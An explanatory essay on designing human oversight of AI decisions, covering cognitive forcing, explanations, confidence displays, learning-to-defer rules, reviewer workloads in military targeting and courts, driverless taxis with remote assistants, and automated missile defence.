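Asking people to answer before they see the AI's suggestion is one kind of cognitive forcing, which adds a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the person reason about the case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation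 immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| In all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong advice but didn't make them more accurate overall, and when the advice was wrong they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 67% with forcing and 72% without it, so forcing probably raised *c* and lowered *r* in the joint-accuracy formula. If the same rates applied to a machine that was right 90% of the time, forcing would reduce overall accuracy from about 66% to 63%. The drop in *r* is small enough to be chance, but a drop like this would explain how a design can reduce over-reliance without improving decisions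 overall.

Participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs helped people who enjoyed effortful thinking choose both the right ingredient and the best replacement. The improvement among other participants was too small to distinguish from chance.

Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. That task is much closer to a bail decision than choosing ingredients is. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors. A pause that makes people think at first may become routine after many cases in a day.

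Forcing is also the wrong remedy for people who underuse good advice. In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians diagnosed difficult kidney cases correctly 57.5% of the time with an AI and 37.2% without it, while GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. Clinicians rarely replaced a right answer with a wrong one because of the AI. Most of the remaining loss came from clinicians failing to benefit from the AI's right answers. A design that made them more resistant to the AI could have increased that loss. An institution should therefore find out which error its reviewers make most often before it chooses a design.

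### Explanations that people can check

Explanations are meant to help people spot bad reasoning by an AI, but they can also just make its advice more convincing. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working out the answer alone. A legal citation meets this condition because anyone can look up the case. A list of the factors behind a risk score usually doesn't, because a judge would have to make her own assessment of the defendant to know whether the factors were weighted sensibly.

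A common type of explanation, called SHAP, shows how much each fact raised or lowered the AI's estimate. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), people estimated house prices with an AI's help, and those who saw SHAP explanations tended to stay closer to the AI's figure. This helps or hurts depending on whether the figure is right. Steyvers and colleagues, cited in *Who Does What?*, found that explanations led people to overestimate how often a language model's answers were correct.

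In the meal experiment, explanations didn't protect people from the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and its suggestion appeared immediately, only 8% picked the right ingredient. The experiment can't show how much harm explanations do, because everyone who saw the AI's suggestions also saw explanations.

A useful explanation would direct the reviewer to evidence she can check quickly. For a proposed target, this might be the latest dated photograph next to the one the label is based on. For a risk score, it might be the record of each missed court date, so the judge could see that the defendant missed one because he was in hospital. Checking takes time, and a reviewer without that time may feel reassured simply because evidence is provided.

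### When a confidence figure helps

A confidence display shows the machine's estimate of how likely it is to be right. The display is calibrated if these estimates match how often the machine is right. For example, it should be right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. But a calibrated display doesn't always help people decide which answers to check. If a machine is right in 90% of cases and reports 90% confidence every time, its display is perfectly calibrated but gives no reason to check one answer over another.

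Suppose instead that the machine reports 97% confidence in 800 of 1,000 cases and 62% in the other 200, and both figures are accurate. It makes 24 errors in the first group and 76 in the second. A reviewer who checks only the 200 doubtful cases will see 76 of the 100 errors, whereas 200 cases chosen at random would contain about 20. But she may approve the other 24 unchecked, and they could include the worst mistakes. Software that relies on an outdated record can report high confidence about a building whose use changed years ago.

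One group in the meal experiment saw the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain, and did no better than those who saw only the explanation. This is weak evidence against confidence displays, because the researchers simulated the AI and didn't set out to test calibration. A figure for the AI's overall accuracy is the same for every case, so it doesn't show which predictions to doubt. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw the prediction of a program they knew to be 68% accurate. Participants changed their predictions in only a minority of cases.

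In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the confidence of the language model, GPT-5-mini, was about the same when it was wrong as when it was right. An institution should therefore check a model's confidence figures on its own cases before showing them to reviewers, and check again when the cases change.

### Learning to defer

A confidence display leaves the reviewer to decide where to look. In "learning to defer", software decides which cases go to a person and settles the rest itself. It passes on a case when

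*L*ₚ + *a* < *L*ₘ

*L*ₚ is the expected loss if the person decides, which is the chance of an error times the harm it would do. *L*ₘ is the same for the machine, and *a* is the loss from asking, mostly the person's time. In the invented example below, an error does one unit of harm and asking counts as 0.05 units, so asking 20 times is as bad as making one error.

| Case | Machine's chance of error | Person's chance of error | Person's loss plus cost of asking | Who decides |
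|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 10% | 0.15 | Machine |
| B | 20% | 18% | 0.23 | Machine |
| C | 40% | 15% | 0.20 | Person |

The total expected loss is 0.03 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.43. It would be 0.63 if the machine decided all three cases and 0.58 if the person did. The machine keeps case B, although the person is slightly more accurate, because the improvement isn't worth her time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a standard version of the rule with no penalty for asking, which would also pass case B to her.

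The rule depends on an accurate estimate of how often the person is wrong. If she gets cases like C wrong 45% of the time, passing one to her brings a loss of 0.50, worse than the machine's 0.40. Such estimates can also go out of date within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of cancer-free cases early in the morning and 72% later the same morning.

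Mou and colleagues built a system that learns how a person's accuracy changes during a session. They tested it on labelling photographs, with simulated people whose accuracy followed the records of three real ones. The first simulated person's accuracy fell sharply towards the end. Together, that person and the machine got 90.4% right under the standard rule and about 93.7% under the new one. The gains for the other two were about two percentage points and one percentage point. When the researchers replayed the three real people's answers, the gains were similar, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

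The system measures the person's accuracy only on the cases it passes to her. If it stops passing her cases when she is tired, it can't detect that she has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest passing her an occasional case to check. They also warn that employers could use the accuracy records to monitor individual workers. They haven't tested the system with clinicians or content moderators at work.

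Passing someone more cases can itself make her less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) proposes a method that accounts for this by tracking a person's accumulated workload. A simple model shows why it matters. Suppose the machine gets 40% of its hard cases wrong. A person who receives *k* of them an hour gets 10% wrong, plus one percentage point for every case she receives in that hour. Asking again costs 0.05 a case, so the hourly benefit of passing her *k* cases is

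*k*(0.40 − 0.05 − 0.10 − 0.01*k*) = *k*(0.25 − 0.01*k*)

The benefit is greatest at 12 or 13 cases an hour, where it is worth 1.56 errors avoided. A rule that considers each case separately ignores that every additional case makes her worse at all the others. It keeps passing her cases until she has 24, because even then her loss plus the cost of asking (0.39) is just below the machine's loss (0.40). By that point the benefit has fallen to 0.24.

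Learning to defer also means that no human checks the cases the machine decides itself, including those it gets wrong with high confidence. Where the rules require a person to approve every decision, the same estimates could instead determine how long that person spends on each one.

### How many minutes does each target get?

The time for each check depends on how many cases an institution accepts, how many reviewers it employs and how many of them look at each case. The table gives examples for 1,000 targets that need checking in 24 hours. The staffing is hypothetical, and each reviewer spends eight of the 24 hours reviewing.

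| Reviewers (hypothetical) | Minutes per target, one check | Minutes per check, two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 24 | 12 |
| 125 | 60 | 30 |

If a proper check takes half an hour and two people must do it independently, checking 1,000 targets a day requires 125 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. A commander with 20 reviewers could approve 160 targets a day to that standard. If he insists on 1,000, his reviewers will have less than five minutes for each check, whatever the written procedure requires.

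He could also divide the time unevenly. Twenty reviewers working eight hours have 9,600 minutes between them, enough for three minutes on each of 800 straightforward targets and 36 minutes on each of 200 doubtful ones. In workshops held by Faas and colleagues, people checking an AI's marking felt better about concentrating on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses than about going through every answer. But an error in the "straightforward" pile would get almost no scrutiny, so some of those targets, chosen at random, should get the longer check too.

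### Judges

For judges, the simplest change is to record a provisional decision before they see the score. Courts could also record why a judge follows or overrides a recommendation, which would help them tell useful private information from noise. Asking for reasons only when a judge overrides it would make agreeing easier than disagreeing. Disagreeing is harder still with RisCanvi, a tool that scores inmates' risk of reoffending in Catalonia, because a second person must validate any change an official makes to its estimate. Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the inmates it classed as high-risk went on to reoffend. The validation rule may not be why officials disagree so rarely.

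Judges also need to learn how their decisions turned out. News reports mostly cover releases that went badly, and a judge who sees only her failures may just become harsher. A court could tell her that, of the last 100 people she released with a particular score, 85 came back to court and were not arrested again. This wouldn't show her how the defendants she jailed would have behaved if released, but courts that assign cases at random could show her how similar defendants behaved after more lenient colleagues released them. Gathering these figures takes months.

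The field trials in Dane County and Utah varied whether judges saw a score, but not when they saw it or whether they later learned the outcomes. The evidence on asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's comes from lay people judging invented defendants and from doctors working on written or recorded cases.

### Drivers

A car can estimate whether its driver is able to take over. Provisional answers and planted errors don't suit driving, because a driver has no time to write down an answer and nobody can safely plant errors on a public road. A takeover request is a kind of deferral and, like other deferrals, it fails when the system misjudges the person. Suppose a car approaching roadworks has a 2% chance of crashing if it carries on. The chance is 0.1% if an attentive driver takes over, 5% if she takes over after reading her phone, and 0.5% if the car stops at the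 roadside. The car should hand over control if the driver is attentive and stop if she is distracted.

Attention monitoring therefore lets the car choose the safest of its options, as well as reminding drivers to pay attention. The car must also detect the problem early enough to stop somewhere safe, and frequent false alarms are another drawback. Carmakers already use attention monitoring on public roads, but the ratings described earlier don't measure how many crashes it prevents, and the takeover experiments took place mostly in simulators.

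### Targeting staff

At Minab, reviewers would have needed to know how old the evidence was. Targeting software could show the dates of the latest image and the last human review beside every label, and block any target whose evidence is too old. But if the age limit is too strict, reviewers will get too many warnings. If the software flags 600 of 1,000 targets and each takes 15 minutes to recheck, the work will take 150 hours, nearly all of the 160 hours that 20 reviewers have in a day. Reviewers under that pressure will be tempted to dismiss warnings, so the commander has to accept a shorter target list or provide more reviewers.

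A second reviewer should receive the location and recent images but not the label, and should write down what she thinks is there. The check is weaker if she sees the first reviewer's answer. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested that weaker arrangement with radiologists, who reviewed a first reading by an AI or a colleague. The odds that they overturned a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI, so people don't always defer to a machine more than to a colleague. But final accuracy, unadjusted for how often the first reading was right, was lower when the AI read first. In an ordinary screening population, the AI-first arrangement would also have recalled an estimated 20.8% of women for further tests, compared with 16.8% when a colleague read first.

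Reviewers also need the authority to stop a strike, and sometimes to halt all strikes on a list. A command could fully check 50 randomly chosen targets from a list of 1,000 and halt all the strikes if three or more targets were wrong. If a tenth of the targets on the list were wrong and the full checks found every error, this rule would trigger a halt 89% of the time. If only one target in 100 were wrong, it would trigger a mistaken halt about 1% of the time. At half an hour each, the 50 checks would take 25 hours of staff time. A halt could also let some real targets escape, and a reviewer whose superiors punish her for unnecessary halts will soon stop ordering them.

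Little public evidence exists on how well any of these measures work in targeting. After Minab, Palantir added warnings about inconsistent intelligence. This is the closest to a field test so far, but Palantir hasn't published how many wrong targets the warnings miss or how many warnings are false. A military command could test the warnings by planting outdated records in an exercise.

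## When is it better to remove the human or the machine?

Tests like those described above may show that people and software decide worse together than one of them would alone. An institution can then let the software decide alone, or go back to having people decide without it.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat (SAE Level 4) in several American cities. The most recent peer-reviewed comparison of their crash rates with those of human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), by Waymo's own researchers. They found that over 56.7 million driverless miles, the taxis had 85% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had. The largest difference was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the taxis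 had 96% fewer injury crashes.

The researchers calculated human crash rates from police reports and official mileage in the same cities, leaving out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. They then adjusted those rates for where the taxis drive. If human drivers crash once per million miles in quiet districts and five times per million downtown, and drive 80% of their miles in the quiet districts, they average 1.8 crashes per million miles. But taxis that drive half their miles downtown should be compared with a human rate of 3. The researchers also raised the human rate of injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that people don't report to the police.

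On its safety website, Waymo applies the same method to 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026 and reports 82% fewer injury crashes. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74%. These newer figures are the company's own and haven't been peer reviewed.

Outside researchers reached a similar conclusion by a different method. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the insurers' institute IIHS read reports of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher, based on only two crashes. The study is a preprint, and the researchers call their judgements subjective.

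The size of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues estimate the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71 on its website. Waymo's estimate includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy streets, and the two estimates probably also cover different areas. Waymo's cars have a lower injury crash rate than either estimate.

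Injury comparisons also favour cars with nobody inside. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the more severe crashes of several companies' driverless cars with those of human drivers. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human crashes and 28% of the driverless ones, but the driverless share rose to 44% when the car had someone in it. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the difference. (An empty car that can't injure a passenger is a real benefit, unless empty trips add traffic.)

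None of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied killed anyone, but that is weak evidence about the risk of death. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none.

Human averages also include drunk and distracted drivers, so beating them doesn't show that the software drives better than a careful person. These studies don't compare a driverless taxi with the same taxi under a trained supervisor, either. They do support replacing ordinary drivers on the kinds of road where Waymo operates.

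Removing the driver also changes the pattern of errors. A person who drives past a stopped school bus endangers the children at that stop, but a software fault can repeat the mistake in every car. Reports of Waymo's cars illegally passing school buses continued after the company tried to fix such a fault, so NHTSA is investigating whether the fix worked, in a probe covering nearly 2,900 cars, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). If a fix works, a company can correct all of its cars at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

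### The people who stay on call

Driverless taxis still depend on people. When Waymo's software encounters something unusual, it can send a request to a remote assistant, who looks at live camera images and may suggest a lane or a path. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped* explains that the software can use the suggestion but keeps control of the car. Some of Waymo's American staff can also move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to clear a traffic lane. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that staff had done this only in training. Tesla lets remote staff drive its robotaxis directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*.

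These low speeds make sense because the connection adds a delay, which is about a quarter of a second for Waymo's staff in the Philippines, according to *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp* in the Swedish trade paper Elektroniktidningen. In that time a car travels 3.4 metres at 30 mph, 1.1 metres at 10 mph and about 20 centimetres at 2 mph. The assistant's reaction time adds to the delay. A short delay hardly matters when someone is advising a stationary car, but a remote assistant can't prevent a crash that is two seconds away.

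In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to its statement *Advice not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per assistant, though not every car is on the road at once. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) takes this as proof that the software handles the vast majority of situations alone, and adds that China long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted by Futurism, thinks companies don't disclose how often they use remote help because it would show how far the cars are from real autonomy. Seven companies answered Senator Ed Markey's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous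 vehicles* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of Waymo's safety record is due to its assistants.

The average number of cars per assistant also doesn't show how long cars wait when many need help at once. Suppose an assistant has 43 cars, and each needs help once an hour for 30 seconds. The assistant is busy only about a third of the time, but if all 43 cars request help in the same minute, the last one waits more than 20 minutes. Something similar seems to have happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when robotaxis stood still in busy streets. Waymo said that a surge of requests from its cars to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights had created a backlog, which caused delays. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* (2026) blames dependence on a good internet connection.

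Remote assistants can also make mistakes. All seven companies told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office (2026) says an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

### A car without pedals

Tesla's Cybercab goes further by having no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. A passenger can't press the accelerator by mistake, as the driver in Katy may have done, but also can't brake if the software misses a red light.

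Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on September 3, 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA wants to know how much Tesla's certification relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab. Tesla has answered the agency's 21 questions, but the public version of its answers contains no information, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*.

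In October, NHTSA also began evaluating a petition, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools. The petitioner supplied three links to videos, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate. Waymo's good record doesn't show whether the Cybercab is safe, because the two companies use different software and sensors. Comparing their safety records would require Tesla's driverless mileage, but IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers such figures.

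### Letting the driver drive

Carmakers can also give the steering back to the person and keep the software as a safeguard. With automatic emergency braking, the car brakes if the driver fails to react to an obstacle. The driver stays alert because she has something to do, and the software keeps watch, which people do badly. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2017 that cars with collision warnings and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as similar cars without them. In 2024, the institute reported little evidence that Level 2 systems, which also steer, prevent crashes.

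There is currently better evidence for manual driving with automatic braking than for supervised (Level 2) automation. That could change if Level 2 systems improve, but improving them also makes them harder to supervise.

### Missiles

A warship under missile attack may have no time for anyone to approve each shot. The curve of the earth hides a low-flying missile from the ship's radar until it is close. If the radar is *h* metres above the water and the missile flies at *m* metres, the radar can first detect it at a distance in kilometres of about

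4.12 × (√*h* + √*m*)

A radar 20 metres up can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from at most 28 km away. A missile travelling at 900 metres per second, more than twice the speed of sound, covers this distance in 31 seconds. If an officer needs ten seconds to approve a shot, she can approve three before the missile hits. Firing two interceptors at each of eight missiles would need 16 approvals.

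Navies therefore let some defensive weapons fire automatically and have people set limits in advance. The weapon protects a particular ship or base and has a limited range. The crew switches on the automatic mode when it expects an attack and can switch it off again. The weapon also fires only at objects that match a profile, such as something fast heading towards the ship. The commander uses her judgement to choose these settings, so she has to know what else might match them.

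The limits can fail. In 1991, during the Gulf War, an automatic Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at radar decoys released by the battleship USS Missouri, and several rounds hit the Missouri. In 2003, the Patriot's criteria for identifying a missile were also too broad. But at sea, far from air traffic, very few harmless objects behave like an incoming missile, and waiting for approval could get everyone on board killed.

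This reasoning mostly doesn't extend to attacks on people. A fighter has no speed or flight path that sets him apart from a civilian. It also becomes unlawful to attack him once he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and the sign of that may be a raised hand or a man lying still. A limit on target type therefore can't provide the same protection.

Attacking usually involves less time pressure than defending too, because an army planning an attack can often wait or call it off, while a ship can't delay an incoming missile. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could behave better than soldiers in war, partly because a machine doesn't need to protect itself and so can take risks that a frightened soldier wouldn't. This also means that, even in defence, an unmanned gun can hold its fire while a person looks at the target.

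The best case for an exception is a closed strip of land around a base during an assault. Soldiers may have only seconds to respond, and closing the area might keep most civilians out. It would still not protect a lost farmer or a surrendering deserter. The International Committee of the Red Cross would not allow the exception because it wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

### The claim to a human judge

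Software could make courts more consistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants while another in the same court granted it to 88%. A points-based tool gives the same score to everyone with the same recorded facts. In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm also made better decisions than judges about whom to jail. But consistency helps only if the rule is good, because a badly placed threshold repeats the same mistake for every similar defendant.

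Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made by software alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The GDPR doesn't cover criminal proceedings, but Article 11 of a companion directive on law enforcement similarly lets governments authorise automated decisions if the person can obtain human intervention.

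Aziz Huq, an American law professor, thinks a general right to a human decision is a mistake. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers whether accuracy, participation or the need for reasons could justify such a right, and concludes that none does in all cases. People are often inaccurate, and their reasons can also be hard to examine. He would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would let people challenge inaccurate or discriminatory software.

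The argument for a defendant's right to a human judge is stronger if it separates the things a human judge is supposed to provide, such as a hearing and reasons. Being heard means that the decision-maker takes in what the defendant says and might change the decision as a result. Software can now process a spoken statement, so being heard doesn't obviously require a human. Being given reasons lets the defendant find a mistake and appeal. A points table can make this easier than a judge who says only that she considered everything, but a complex model may not.

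In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered a human judge fairer than an AI judge, but the gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing or gave a decision that people could understand. This suggests that people value human judges partly for the procedure, though the study measured opinions about invented cases, not the experience of defendants.

Answerability is harder to replace. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, those who judge should also be liable to be judged. Software can't meet that condition because, unlike a human judge, it could never be a defendant. Their argument doesn't depend on accuracy, so improving the software wouldn't refute it. It is strongest when a court condemns someone and much weaker for tasks like scheduling a hearing.

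### California's vote

California's legislature passed a law in 2018 to replace cash bail with risk assessment. Courts would have released most low-risk defendants and held high-risk ones for a hearing. The bail industry, which the law would have put out of business, forced a referendum, and in November 2020 about 56% of voters rejected the law.

Opponents had different reasons. Bail companies were defending their business. Human Rights Watch opposed cash bail but argued that the tools would build racial bias into decisions and that the law gave judges too much power to jail people before trial. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that had promoted risk assessment for years, withdrew its support that year for similar reasons.

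The vote preserved cash bail, which can free a dangerous defendant who has money and keep a harmless one in jail for lack of it. It didn't ban risk scores, and some counties kept using them. So the case for removing a tool depends on what courts will use instead.

In 2017, Kentucky began letting pretrial staff release some low-risk people charged with minor, nonviolent offences without waiting for a judge. A defendant who would have been freed at a hearing loses little by not having one. A court could apply the same principle more widely by automatically releasing people with low risk scores but requiring a judge's decision before anyone goes to jail.

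### What should decide the choice

Removing the human is easiest to defend when outsiders can count the machine's mistakes. Crashes leave evidence whether a person or software is driving, so a regulator can take an unsafe robotaxi off the road. Courts and armies rarely get such complete evidence of their mistakes. Good test results can't fully make up for this, because the people and places in the tests may differ from those where the software is later used.

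A person who can't respond before the harm occurs isn't a real check on the machine. The institution then has to choose between letting the machine act within set limits and not using it. If the institution created the time pressure, it can also slow the process down.

Automation is better suited to decisions that can be reversed. A driverless taxi that stops for no reason can drive on, and a court can call back a defendant it released by mistake, provided he hasn't fled or hurt anyone. Missile defence is an exception because, although its errors can kill, waiting for a human to decide can kill more people.

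A hearing before a human judge is worth most when the decision expresses blame or takes away someone's freedom, and when the judge has time to listen. That is a reason to keep the judge, but she may not need a risk tool's score. If an experiment shows that the tool doesn't improve her decisions, as one did in Dane County, the court could drop it and spend the money on longer hearings.
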